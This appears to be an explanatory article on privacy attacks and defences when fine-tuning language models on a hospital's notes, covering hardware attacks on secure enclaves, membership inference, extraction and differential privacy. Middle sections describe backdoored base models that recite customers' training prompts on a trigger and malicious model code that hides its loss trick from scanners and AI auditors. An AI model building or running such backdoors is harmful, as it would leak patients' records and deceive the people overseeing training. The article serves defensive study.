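A team led by KU Leuven built Battering RAM. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap, and many of them then built TEE.fail, which extended the approach to current servers with DDR5 memory.

| Attack | Products affected | What the researchers achieved | Cost of the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Read and altered protected SGX memory; defeated SEV-SNP's attestation | About $50 |
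| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Extracted a machine's attestation key | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Extracted attestation keys and forged reports | Under $1,000 |

(SGX is Intel's older technology, which protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines. Intel also uses it to sign the reports for TDX.)

The stolen attestation keys are the most serious result. With one, a provider could sign a report stating that the hospital's approved program is running on a protected machine when it is running on an ordinary one. The hospital's check would pass, and its key service would release the decryption key. TEE.fail also showed that a forged processor report makes it possible to run AI workloads that look confidential but have no protection, without breaking NVIDIA's GPUs directly. This works because trust in a confidential GPU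 depends partly on the processor's attestation of the virtual machine connected to it.

Intel and AMD replied that they do not claim their products prevent physical attacks on the memory connection, and AMD said it planned no fix. NVIDIA answered that physical security, together with the processor's own controls, reduces the risk to its GPUs. These replies match the companies' published threat models and are reasonable for a customer worried about hackers or a curious cloud administrator working remotely. They are less reassuring for a customer who wants protection from the provider itself, because a provider that owns its servers has the physical access and software control that the attacks need.

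Researchers' threat models don't always reflect how practical physical attacks are. Schambach and colleagues assume an attacker who can probe memory and rely on TDX to resist that attacker, although TEE.fail had already shown that it can't. Cohere lists physical attacks among its remaining risks, but its examples are power analysis and invasive chip probing, which suggest a well-equipped laboratory, whereas the equipment for Battering RAM costs less than a textbook.

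An attacker can read the notes from the memory bus only during the run, so someone who copies the encrypted files a year later can't use this attack. A forged attestation report is useful only if the hospital sends its data afterwards, and a manufacturer can revoke a stolen key once it learns of the theft.

A customer can also choose a service whose operator doesn't own the machines. If the software company rents its servers from a large cloud, its staff have no physical access to them, and the cloud company's technicians would have to betray their employer's customer. The customer then trusts two companies not to collude instead of trusting one company, and MPC relies on the same assumption about its servers. This protection depends on knowing where the machine is. An attestation report identifies the chip and the software but not the building, so a provider with a stolen key could run the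 job on its own premises.

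## What the results reveal even when the computation is hidden

Even if the cryptography holds, the chips are sound, and nobody at the provider ever reads a discharge note, whoever receives the job's results can still learn private information from them. A secure protocol hides everything except its opened values, the numbers it lets one party see in the clear. If the protocol opens logits to the customer, the customer can use them to copy the provider's adapter. If it opens the finished adapter to the provider, the provider can study it for traces of the notes. And if a dishonest developer supplied the base model, the finished model may leak far more than an ordinary one would.

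### Copying the adapter during training

Xie and colleagues measured how closely a customer can copy the provider's adapter from the values that some protocols return during training. They attacked SAP, which reveals hidden states, and PrivTuner and SecP-Tuning, which reveal only logits.

In each test the provider had something worth stealing. It started with a RoBERTa-Large adapter that it had already trained on its own examples (4,000 of them for most tasks), and the protocol trained this adapter further on the customer's 16 examples per class. The customer knows the public base model and the adapter's shape. To copy the adapter, it creates a new one of the same shape, θ̂, and adjusts it to minimize

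Σₜ ‖g(Xₜ; θ̂) − oₜ‖²

where Xₜ is the customer's own batch at step t, oₜ is what the protocol opened for that batch, and g is the part of the model that produced it. The sum can cover a single step.

Some simulated customers used only their ordinary batch of 32 examples. Others added 512 public sentences to each batch as extra probes, which don't count toward the loss.

The table shows how often the copy and the provider's adapter predicted the same label on test inputs, in percent, after the customer had seen one step. The column for a local model gives the agreement a customer would get anyway, by training on its own examples without any protocol. (It applies to SAP and PrivTuner; the figures for SecP-Tuning are up to 2.5 points lower.)

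| Task | Local model | SAP, hidden states | PrivTuner, logits and extra sentences | SecP-Tuning, logits and extra sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 90.6 | 99.2 | 97.8 | 94.3 |
| Yelp | 92.2 | 99.5 | 98.3 | 94.7 |
| AG News | 89.8 | 98.6 | 95.3 | 93.9 |
| RTE | 72.4 | 93.0 | 87.8 | 82.9 |

On the three easy tasks, a customer's own model already agrees with the provider's adapter about nine times in ten, so 94% agreement is a modest gain. RTE is a better test because the provider's extra examples matter more there. The customer's local model answered 65.1% of the questions correctly and the provider's adapter 76.8%. The copy made from SAP's hidden states answered 74.8% correctly, so it gave the customer most of the adapter's advantage over the local model.

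Hidden states reveal more than logits because they contain many more numbers. In RoBERTa-Large, each token's hidden state has 1,024 numbers. If SAP reveals all of them, a batch of 32 film-review sentences gives the customer about 557,000 numbers to fit an adapter of 131,072 weights. The same batch has only 64 logits. Without the extra sentences, the copies made from logits were barely better than the local model on the easy tasks and worse on RTE, where they agreed with the original only 67% to 69% of the time.

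Opening values less often doesn't help much, since fitting the copy to the last 100 steps instead of one raised the agreement by at most 2.5 points. SecP-Tuning leaked the least because its logits come from the trial variations its search algorithm proposes, not from the adapter itself.

The protocols' security proofs still hold, because security is defined by comparison with an imaginary trusted party that would give the customer the same values, and the customer could use those values to make the same copy.

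A hospital that is entitled to the finished adapter gains nothing from this attack. The attack threatens a provider that wants to sell one adapter to many customers while each of them helps train it. VeilTune's protection for such a provider requires hiding even the training loss graph that ordinary services routinely show their customers.

### Reading the topic of the training file

The trained weights carry information about the customer's data to whoever holds the adapter. The topic of the training file, such as heart disease, is the easiest thing to recover, and learning it harms no patient. Learning that a named patient's note was in the file does harm that patient, and recovering the note itself harms her much more.

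*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only logits. The attacker runs ordinary web text through the base model and the tuned model, finds the 100 vocabulary entries whose logits rose most at each position, and counts which entries turn up most often. A thousand texts of 30 tokens each are enough. A model tuned on cake recipes gives the word "cake" a slightly higher score even in a passage unrelated to baking, where no one would notice the change in the model's answers.

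They tested this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about how AI systems grade answers, and then trained again to hide them. A single pass produced words related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" ranked near the top, and one belief was that recipes with chocolate get higher marks. The results also depended on the choice of web text. Spanish or multilingual text produced words for colours, which related to a belief about answers in Spanish.

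The method can also reveal the format of the training documents. For a model tuned on false facts about both baking and Python code, a clustering step separated the baking words from the coding words and found a third group, almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the training documents' headings. A hospital's standard headings could show up in the same way.

Mixing ordinary text into the training file weakens the signal, but with two parts of ordinary text to one part of the real data, the method still found more relevant words than an earlier technique. Someone has to interpret the resulting list of words, though, and "chocolate" alone doesn't reveal what the model learned about chocolate. Many of the test models were trained on synthetic documents about a narrow subject, which makes them easier to interpret than a model trained on varied data. The attacker also needs complete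 logits from both models. A provider that holds the adapter and knows the base model can compute these, but a user who sees only text answers can't.

Weights can also show roughly how the file was divided between topics. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, start from the fact that training moves the weights from one known point, the base model, to another, the tuned model. They create 15 points along the way by averaging the two sets of weights in different proportions. At each point they take sample texts from every candidate topic and compute

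−g · v / ‖v‖

where g is the gradient for a sample text and v is the step that remains to the tuned model. The score is high if training on that text would have pushed the model towards where it actually ended up. Topics with a large share of the training file should get higher scores, and a small network converts the scores into percentages.

On four datasets, the estimated shares were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, compared with 15.4 for guessing that all topics were equally common. Some individual results were weaker. For GPT-2 on a dataset with ten topics, the error was 6.3 or 6.4 points with the best settings, while the equal guess was off by 6.9 and a simple membership test by 5.9. The method also assumes that the attacker knows the possible topics and has examples of each, and the most accurate version requires fine-tuning dozens of practice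 models. Someone who wanted to know what share of a hospital's notes came from its psychiatric ward could meet these conditions. However, BERT and GPT-2 are much smaller than the models that companies tune today, and Huang and colleagues leave larger ones to future work.

### Finding data that would do the same job

A competitor may not need the hospital's actual notes if it can find other data that trains an equally good model. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) test this in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*. Their attacker has the base and tuned weights and a large collection of public text. It labels each text with the tuned model's answer and computes the gradient. It then picks texts one at a time so that their combined gradient points in the direction of the change from the base weights to the tuned ones. To reduce computation, it uses only the gradient of the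 last layer, compressed to 4,096 numbers.

| What the victim's model does | Trained on random public texts | Trained on the selected texts | Trained on the real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts news into 4 topics (accuracy) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Sorts facts into 14 topics (accuracy) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Judges film reviews (accuracy) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| Continues web text, Llama 3.2 3B (perplexity, lower is better) | 3.31 | 2.30 | 2.01 |

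In the three classification tasks, the selected texts were Wikipedia passages, and the attacker had never seen any of the real news stories or film reviews. The selected texts did not reconstruct the training data. In the web-text test, they were hardly any closer in meaning to the real texts than random ones were. With a smaller Llama model, choosing the texts with the lowest perplexity worked almost as well, at 2.63 compared with 2.61. The weights mostly revealed what the model could do, which matters much less to a patient whose records were used for training than to a company protecting a trade secret.

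The privacy risk grows if some of the training data is already public. When Morris and colleagues mixed the real training texts into the public collection, the selected set came closer to the real one as the share of real texts grew. Random selection would also improve somewhat, but they conclude that an attacker may be able to locate leaked training data this way.

### Was this record in the file?

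In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to determine whether it was in the training file. A model usually has a lower loss on texts it was trained on, so an unusually low loss suggests that the record was in the file. But some texts are easy for any model to predict, so it helps to compare the tuned model's loss with the base model's, which is also low on those texts.

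Recent attacks make this comparison with little computation. The attack in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses the tokens the tuned model gets wrong, because where it predicts the right token, the base model usually does too, so those positions reveal little about membership. It takes only two passes per record and doesn't require training practice models. Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, rely on the fact that by the end of training, further training on a record from the file would barely lower its loss, while a new record still has room to improve. They imitate that further training by putting carefully chosen text in the model's prompt, so the attacker never needs the weights.

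In one test in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), the best attack scored 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most of the others scored about 0.6. With false alarms on 10% of the records that weren't in the file, the best attack caught 30% of those that were. With false alarms on 1%, it caught 5.3%.

If the hospital trained on notes from 500 of its 10,000 patients, running that attack on all 10,000 at the strict setting would correctly flag about 27 patients and wrongly flag 95. A flagged patient would have a 22% chance of having been in the training file, compared with 5% before the test. This is poor evidence about any one person, but an insurer with many customers might still find it useful. The attack also clearly reveals more than the attacks on HE-OFT's single linear layer, which scored 0.49 to 0.53.

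The hospital can use the same attack as a test. If it holds back a hundred notes from training, then before it lets anyone else query the model, it can measure how well an attacker would distinguish those notes from the ones it trained on.

### Getting the text back

Extraction is the most serious leak because the attacker obtains training text it didn't have. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), researchers commonly take 100 tokens from a training text, give the model the first 50, and check whether it produces the other 50.

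A match between a model's output and a training record doesn't always prove memorization. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) notes that a capable model will repeat almost any sentence if the prompt includes it and asks the model to repeat it, whether or not the sentence was in the training data. The paper proposes measuring how likely the model is to produce comparable texts it never trained on, and counting a match as extraction only if the matched text is clearly more likely. This matters for the hospital because discharge notes are full of stock phrases, and a model that completes "discharged home in" with "stable condition" has probably leaked nothing.

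A model can easily absorb a small training file. The hospital's 500 notes come to about a megabyte, while a rank-16 adapter on four matrices in each of Llama 2 7B's 32 blocks has nearly 17 million weights, or about 34 megabytes at two bytes each. The adapter has room for the notes, but training won't necessarily store them word for word. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reviews studies that found that how much a model memorizes depends on the tuning method and the task. Most existing ways of predicting what a model will memorize require some training of that model first. The paper aims to predict it beforehand, from features of the base model and the results of a single earlier fine-tuning run. If that works reliably, a hospital could remove the riskiest notes before starting the job.

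A tuned model may also output text it learned before the tuning. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned three commercial-grade models on novels, after which they reproduced long passages of books word for word. Models tuned on Haruki Murakami's novels also reproduced other authors' books that weren't in the tuning file. Tuning on machine-written text had almost no such effect. The models had memorized the books during pretraining, and later training had suppressed the text without erasing it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an earlier case in which researchers used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to make ChatGPT produce pieces of *New York Times* articles.

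A tuned model that recites somebody's medical history may therefore be repeating something from the open web, and the hospital can only tell by checking its own records. The same mechanism may also expose one customer's data to another. If a provider trains an adapter on one hospital's notes and then lets a second hospital tune it further, the second hospital's training might bring out text from the first hospital's notes. None of these studies tested that case.

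### Base models rigged to release training data

The discussion so far has assumed that the base model's developer is honest. In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind FELID, asked what a dishonest developer could do by publishing a model for others to tune. The developer needs no access to the customer's computers, only a way to send ordinary queries to the fine-tuned model.

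The attack has three stages:

1. Before release, the developer trains the model to obey a special instruction: repeat, word for word, a user's prompt from training that begins with a given word. It practises on 5,000 prompts that the developer knows. For opening words that never occurred, it learns to apologize instead.
2. The customer downloads the model and tunes it on private data.
3. The developer sends the special instruction to the customer's model thousands of times, with common opening words such as "What" and "Generate", and collects the answers.

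Surprisingly, the answers in stage 3 come from the customer's data, not the developer's 5,000 prompts. In stage 1 the model learns to link the instruction to whatever prompts it was most recently trained on. Tuning changes which prompts those are but leaves the link in place.

Zhang and colleagues tested models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on customer files of 5,000 examples. Without knowing anything about the file, the attacker recovered up to 76.3% of the prompts exactly. With a full list of the opening words and their frequencies, the attacker recovered 94.9% from the largest model. A developer that asked an unrigged Qwen model with 7 billion parameters for its training prompts got very little that matched. The rigged models did as well as unrigged ones on general tests, so a customer comparing benchmark scores would see no sign of the rigging.

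The recovery took 2,000 queries for each opening word, or about 100,000 for the fifty common words that covered 88.5% of one file and 96.4% of the other. A hospital that monitored its endpoint would probably notice someone sending the same odd query 2,000 times, unless the attacker spread the queries over many accounts.

Long texts may not be much safer than short ones, because the rigged models mostly made their errors in the first few tokens. When they got the beginning right, they tended to get the rest right too.

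Zhang and colleagues tried several defences:

- **Asking the model directly.** A customer can test for the trick by requesting training data in various wordings. This exposed models that the developer had rigged with a plain-English instruction. But if the developer used a nonsense phrase as the instruction, a plain request recovered 6.2% of the prompts, close to the 4.6% from an honest model, while the nonsense phrase itself recovered 35.9%.
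- **Training for longer.** This made matters worse, because the model memorized the customer's prompts more thoroughly.
- **LoRA, safety training or compressing the finished model to 8 bits.** None of these made much difference.
- **Leaving the prompts out of the loss.** This worked. When training counted the loss only over the answers, the average match between the model's output and real prompts fell from 29.8% to 5.2%.

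(Adding noise in training, the approach known as differential privacy, also stopped the attack, but at the cost of most of the model's accuracy.)

Leaving prompts out of the loss has no downside, and supervised fine-tuning often does so already. But Hugging Face's TRL, a widely used training library, computed the loss over the whole text by default when Zhang and colleagues ran their tests. A hospital that uses a training-loop interface such as Tinker can exclude the prompts itself. With a managed job, it should ask the provider whether they are excluded. This protects only the prompts, here the hospital's notes. The billing codes have to stay in the loss because the model is supposed to learn them.

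### Malicious code shipped with a model

The attack on prompts works poorly on passwords, card numbers and other random strings, because they can't be predicted from ordinary language. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by tampering with the model's code instead of its weights.

Many published models include program files that the user's computer runs when it loads the model. Li and colleagues found that almost half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, need permission to run such code. In their scenario, the customer trains on a computer with no internet connection, and the attacker can only query the finished model and read its text answers.

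During training, the hidden code scans each batch for patterns that look like secrets, such as the token "_key" within four tokens of an equals sign. It numbers each secret it finds and writes a new training example. The prompt is a fake administrator's command containing the number, and the answer is the secret and a check code computed from it. After training, the attacker sends the model the command with each number in order, and recomputes the check codes to tell real secrets from invented ones.

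Training on these extra examples would normally raise the reported loss, which the customer might notice. The code hides it by returning

L_main + (L_hidden − stop(L_hidden))

where L_main is the honest loss, L_hidden is the loss on the secret examples, and stop tells the software to treat a number as a constant. If the honest loss is 1.2 and the hidden one 3.5, the customer sees 1.2 + 3.5 − 3.5, which is 1.2. But the gradient of a constant is zero, so the second 3.5 drops out of the gradient and the model trains on both losses. The code keeps each secret in a buffer and repeats it over several steps. Without the repeats, the attack failed completely.

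Li and colleagues planted artificial secrets in three datasets, at a density they had measured in real company emails, and tuned Llama 3.2 3B with LoRA. The attacker recovered 98.4% of the secrets exactly from a model for writing code, 99.1% from one for summarizing emails, and all of them from one for medical questions. The models' scores on their intended tasks fell by less than 3%. The attack that rigs only the weights recovered none of the secrets. The code attack has a capacity limit, since recovery from the same model fell to 67% when the secrets were nearly twice as dense.

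Four standard code scanners raised no alerts about the malicious code. Li and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Pro audit it 20 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 10 times, and none of the audits recognized an attempt to steal data. A safety filter on the model's answers let through 23% of the secrets in plain text and 94% when the attacker had the model scramble them. The code could also detect when a customer was training with differential privacy and turn it off.

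Li and colleagues acknowledge that someone who carefully traces how data flows through the code could still find the attack, and that unusual updates in the model's last layers might reveal it. They mainly advise refusing to run code that comes with a model and removing passwords and similar strings from the data before training.

### Would hiding the computation help?

| Threat | MPC | Homomorphic encryption | TEE |
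|---|---|---|---|
| The customer copies the provider's adapter | Stops it if the protocol opens nothing to the customer, as in VeilTune | Stops it only if the customer decrypts no hidden states or logits | Stops it if the approved program sends out no such values |
| Someone who holds the adapter studies it for the data | Stops it only if nobody receives the adapter whole | Stops the provider while the adapter stays encrypted under the customer's key | Stops it only if the adapter never leaves the TEE |
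| The base weights are rigged | No | No | No |
| The model's code is malicious | Stops the published attack | Stops it if the provider is honest but curious | No |

None of these methods protects against rigged weights, because each is designed to carry out the training faithfully. Training a rigged model correctly on hidden data still produces a rigged model that has memorized the data. Attestation can prove which weights the job started from, and that would help trace the culprit, but it doesn't show whether the weights are safe.

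The methods differ in who can use the trick afterwards. Under the homomorphic schemes of Rho and FELID, the provider can't query the encrypted adapter, so the danger comes from outsiders the hospital gives access to. In VeilTune, the provider receives the adapter and can query it as often as it likes on its own machines, without the hospital seeing. The published version of VeilTune happens to resist the attack on prompts because it computes the loss only at the blank it asks the model to fill in. A version that trained a model to write text would need to exclude the prompts from the loss to get the same protection.

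Malicious code is easier to stop with cryptography. In MPC, both parties agree on the sequence of operations beforehand, so a program file that comes with the model can't add an extra loss. In VeilTune, however, the customer runs the first 16 blocks itself, on readable text. If it used the model developer's code for this, the code could try to hide information in the hidden states it passes on. Under homomorphic encryption, a malicious provider could add its own operations to the training, but it would have to search for secrets it can't see, which takes comparisons that are extremely slow on encrypted numbers.

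A TEE offers no protection from the code attack, because attestation succeeds for a malicious program just as it does for an honest one. The secrets leave the TEE in the model's weights and then appear in its answers, so the code never has to send them out separately. An audit of the code may miss the attack, so a hospital that relies on attestation would do better to approve only standard model code it already trusts and load only the weights from the developer.

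## Differential privacy for the trained model

Whoever holds the finished adapter can search it for traces of the hospital's notes, no matter how well a protocol hid the training. Differential privacy (DP) limits what any attack can find, including attacks nobody has invented yet. To achieve this, the training program caps each example's influence on the weights and adds random noise.

### The definition

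Take a training procedure M that involves some randomness, a training file D, and a second file D′ that differs from D by one record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair of files and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Suppose S is the set of adapters that complete "Mrs Lee was admitted with" with "sepsis", and that training without Mrs Lee's note would produce such an adapter with probability 1%. If ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.72, so training with her note produces one with probability at most 2.72% plus δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

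The same ratio limits how sure an attacker can become that her note was in the file. Ignoring δ, the adapter can multiply the attacker's odds by at most e^ε. An attacker who starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, can reach 2.72 to 1 when ε is 1, which is 73%. When ε is 8, the odds can reach 2,981 to 1, or 99.97%. For an attacker who starts at probability λ, the bound in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) works out to

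1 / (1 + e^(−ε) · (1 − λ)/λ)

If the hospital trained on notes from 500 of its 10,000 patients, λ is 5%. When an attacker claims that a patient's notes were used, an ε of 1 limits the chance that the claim is correct to about 12.5%. The best membership attack in the previous section's example reached 22% against an ordinary tuned model.

δ allows for rare failures. A program that published each note in full with probability δ, and did nothing else, would satisfy the definition. δ therefore has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. With 500 notes and a δ of 0.00001, that program would have a 0.5% chance of leaking at least one.

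### How DP-SGD works

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Each step goes like this:

1. The program draws a random batch and computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each example, where ordinary training computes only one for the whole batch.
2. It clips each gradient to a maximum length C. If C is 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, shrinks to (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is.
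3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise z with standard deviation σC to every entry, and divides by the batch size B.
4. It uses the result to update the weights as usual.

As a formula, the noisy gradient is

(1/B) · (Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + z)

Each training step adds to the total privacy loss. The privacy blogger Ted shows in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* that publishing two results, each with a privacy loss of at most ε, gives a total loss of at most 2ε. By that rule, 1,000 steps at 0.01 each would add up to at most 10. DP software uses tighter formulas that give a smaller total. It also counts less loss when batches are chosen at random, since a note can't influence a step whose batch doesn't include it. This reduction is smaller for small files, because each note is used more often. With batches of 64, each of the hospital's 500 notes would be used in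 about 128 of the 1,000 steps.

The guarantee covers anything that anyone later computes from the adapter, including every answer the adapted model gives. It holds even if someone tampered with the base weights before training, as long as the training program carries out the private algorithm correctly. But it doesn't cover data used in pretraining, or trial runs that the accounting leaves out. If the hospital tries ten learning rates on its notes and keeps the best, the accounting has to include all ten runs.

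Clipping limits each example's gradient to a maximum length. In an adapter with 131,072 weights, the noise vector is about 362σ times that length, while the gradients of 64 examples add up to at most 64 times that length. Training still works because the noise points in a new random direction at each step, so much of it cancels out, while the gradients point in partly similar directions.

### What counts as one record

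The definition protects one "record", which could be one example, one document, or everything from one person, depending on what the company running the training chooses. Most published results protect single examples. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) call this guarantee uneven in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, because people with more records get less protection.

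By the simplest rule, a guarantee of ε per record becomes kε for someone with k records, and δ grows even faster. If the advertised ε is 1, a patient with five discharge notes has an ε of 5. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that the patient's notes were used in training could then become as much as 99.3% sure. In the Enron email dataset that Chua and colleagues used, the median sender had 2 training records and the most prolific had 5,049, so an ε of 1 per email gives that sender practically no guarantee.

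A training program can protect all of a person's records together by keeping at most k records from each person and adding more noise, or by averaging each person's gradients and clipping the average. Either way, the model learns less. Chua and colleagues tuned GPT-2 small with LoRA on the emails, keeping up to ten per sender. Perplexity rose from 19.5 without DP to 28.5 at an ε of 8 per sender and 35.2 at an ε of 1.

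Even this protects only the senders. Someone whom many colleagues write about appears in those colleagues' records, just as a daughter may appear in both her parents' medical notes.

### Who adds the noise

If the provider runs DP-SGD on an uploaded file, it has already read the notes in it, so the noise protects the patients from people who query the model or obtain a copy of the adapter, but not from the provider. *LLM-CEG*, a 2026 paper on privacy auditing, cites a finding that methods for privately adapting closed models leak queries or training data to the provider.

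The provider also has an incentive to leave out the noise, since training without it produces a better model. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, mention a report that one component of Apple's DP system ran with the protection switched off.

People can instead add noise before anyone else sees their data. Ted's example is a survey on illegal drug use. Each participant secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say yes for heads or no for tails. A drug user then says yes 75% of the time and anyone else 25%, a ratio of 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. If 400 of 1,000 people say yes, the researcher expects about 250 of those answers to come from the second flip. That leaves 150 yes answers from the roughly 500 people who answered truthfully, or 30%.

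To count the diabetics among 500 patients, a trusted party needs to add only one random number to the total. If each patient adds noise separately, the total contains much more noise, and the error is roughly √500, or 22, times as large. *SoK* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026), a survey of systems that combine cryptography with DP, mentions that a Google system of this kind missed a signal common to a million users despite billions of reports.

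A hospital that uploads its notes has the same problem, because the provider sees each note and each one needs enough noise to hide it. The split-model schemes that add noise to hidden states lose much of their accuracy this way. The hospital could instead upload artificial examples. In *DP-SelFT*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a commercial model to write candidate texts from general prompts, and a local program uses the private data, at an ε of 0.3, to build an artificial dataset. They use this dataset only to choose which layers to train. A customer could upload such a dataset without further privacy loss, but they didn't test how well a model trained on it alone would perform.

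### Adding noise to hidden data

Secure computation can hide the notes from the provider while using only the small amount of noise that a trusted party would add. In MPC, the easiest way is for each party to draw part of the noise and add it to its shares, but a party can then subtract its own part from the result. *Private, Efficient, and Accurate* (2022), a protocol for training small models on secret shares, therefore has the parties add more noise than they need. With three parties, each adds noise with half the required variance. The total is 1.5 times the requirement, so the full amount remains if one party subtracts its part.

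The parties can also draw the noise jointly inside the protocol, so that none of them knows it. They turn shared random numbers into shares of a bell-curve value by approximating functions such as logarithms. *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (2026) warns that limited precision can break the guarantee, and that the risk may be worse in MPC than on an ordinary computer. If rounding makes some result possible with Mrs Lee's note and impossible without it, anyone who sees that result knows her note was used.

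The other difficulty is clipping, which requires a square root, a division and a comparison for every example. Capano and colleagues found that it took up to half the running time of their small networks. The share should be lower for LoRA, which trains few weights. VeilTune, the MPC protocol that trains RoBERTa-Large adapters, uses no DP. By a rough count, squaring and rescaling 32 separate gradients of 131,072 numbers would add about 130 megabytes to its 26-gigabyte step. Adding the noise would be easy. Only the provider receives the adapter, so the hospital could draw all the noise and add it to its own shares without sending a message. The clipping would need exact truncation, though, because one truncation failure after clipping could push a number far past the limit.

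With homomorphic encryption, the provider can add noise to a ciphertext with little extra computation. The provider knows the noise, but this is harmless if only the hospital can decrypt the adapter and the provider doesn't share the noise with anyone who queries the model. The polynomials for clipping would add bootstraps to training that is already slow. In a TEE with a confidential GPU, DP-SGD runs as ordinary software, and the hospital can check that the approved program includes it.

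Ge and colleagues designed a system for older GPUs that have no such protection. A TEE on the processor holds the weights and draws the noise, an ordinary GPU computes the clipped gradients, and the TEE recomputes a secret random sample of the steps to catch cheating. Training this way took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than ordinary DP training. The system can show a regulator that the trainer added the noise, but it does not hide the notes from the trainer, because the GPU processes them unencrypted.

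No published system seems to both fine-tune a language model on fully hidden data and add DP noise. Of the 22 systems in Capano and colleagues' survey, 19 are federated, so the data owners do the training. In the other three, servers train on secret-shared data. None of the 22 has servers train on homomorphically encrypted data. The closest system in wide use is Google's phone keyboard, which trains its next-word prediction model on masked, noisy updates from users' phones.

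### What the noise does to quality

Results for classification are fairly good. Sha and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large with LoRA and DP on 1,024 examples per task. On film reviews, accuracy was 92.8% at an ε of 1 and 93.1% at an ε of 10. On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence supports, contradicts or has no bearing on another, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 81.2% over the same range of ε. The smaller OPT-350M scored 34.5% to 38.7% on MNLI, where guessing scores about 33%. Training all of that model's weights worked better than LoRA, although it adds noise to many more numbers.

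Writing is a harder task for models tuned with differential privacy. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 randomly sampled Wikipedia articles and 355 articles about science and AI products that were newer than its pretraining data. The privacy guarantee treated each 512-token stretch of text as one record. The models then wrote articles from the titles of the 355 newer ones, and an automatic checker measured the percentage of claims that agreed with the real article.

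| Version of GPT-J | Articles about AI products | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| Tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Tuned without DP | 37.7 | 56.1 |

On the AI products, which mostly didn't exist when GPT-J was trained, an ε of 8 erased the benefit of fine-tuning. A DP model learned a fact only if it appeared several times in the training file, and the models made false claims where they hadn't learned the facts. Perplexity, the usual measure of quality, didn't reflect these errors, since the DP model often had better perplexity on a topic while getting more facts wrong.

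The hospital's model would probably never learn a billing code that appears in only one or two notes, because DP is designed to stop the model from learning anything specific from a single record.

In *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), GPT-2 tuned without DP reached a perplexity of 7.7 on the clinical notes it was tuned on. With DP, perplexity was 26.6 at an ε of 6.37 and 33.1 at an ε of 0.22, but the model did almost as well on notes it had never seen, so it had memorized very little. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that DP also made preference tuning less effective. At an ε of 16, Qwen2.5-3B picked the response people preferred 55% of the time, compared with 64% without DP and 50% for guessing.

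That run also took six times as long as ordinary training. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) measured slowdowns of 7 to 31 times for Llama 2, depending on the dataset.

### Is a large ε worth anything?

An ε of 8 or 10 theoretically allows an attacker to become almost certain whether a record was in the training data, but in tests it stops nearly all attacks. Lu and colleagues found that at an ε of 10, attacks on a tuned Llama 3.2 1B did little better than guessing. In *LoRA-Leak*, lowering ε further hardly improved protection.

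This is partly because the definition assumes an attacker who knows every record except the one being attacked. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) considers a weaker attacker, who knows a pool of records and that the trainer used a random half of them. The paper proves that some procedures keep this attacker's success rate below two thirds even though they do not satisfy DP for any finite ε.

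The tests can reasonably reassure a hospital, but they only show how today's attacks perform, and the adapter may exist for years. When a provider advertises "differential privacy" with an ε of 10 per example, the evidence for privacy comes mostly from such tests, and the hospital should ask for the ε per patient. Vendors often overstate differential privacy guarantees. NIST's guidelines for evaluating them give the example of a company that promises its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone.

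### Removing names before upload

The hospital could delete names, addresses and record numbers from its notes before it uploads them. Unlike DP training by the provider, this keeps those details from the provider as well. It takes little computing power, and assigning billing codes doesn't require the patient's identity.

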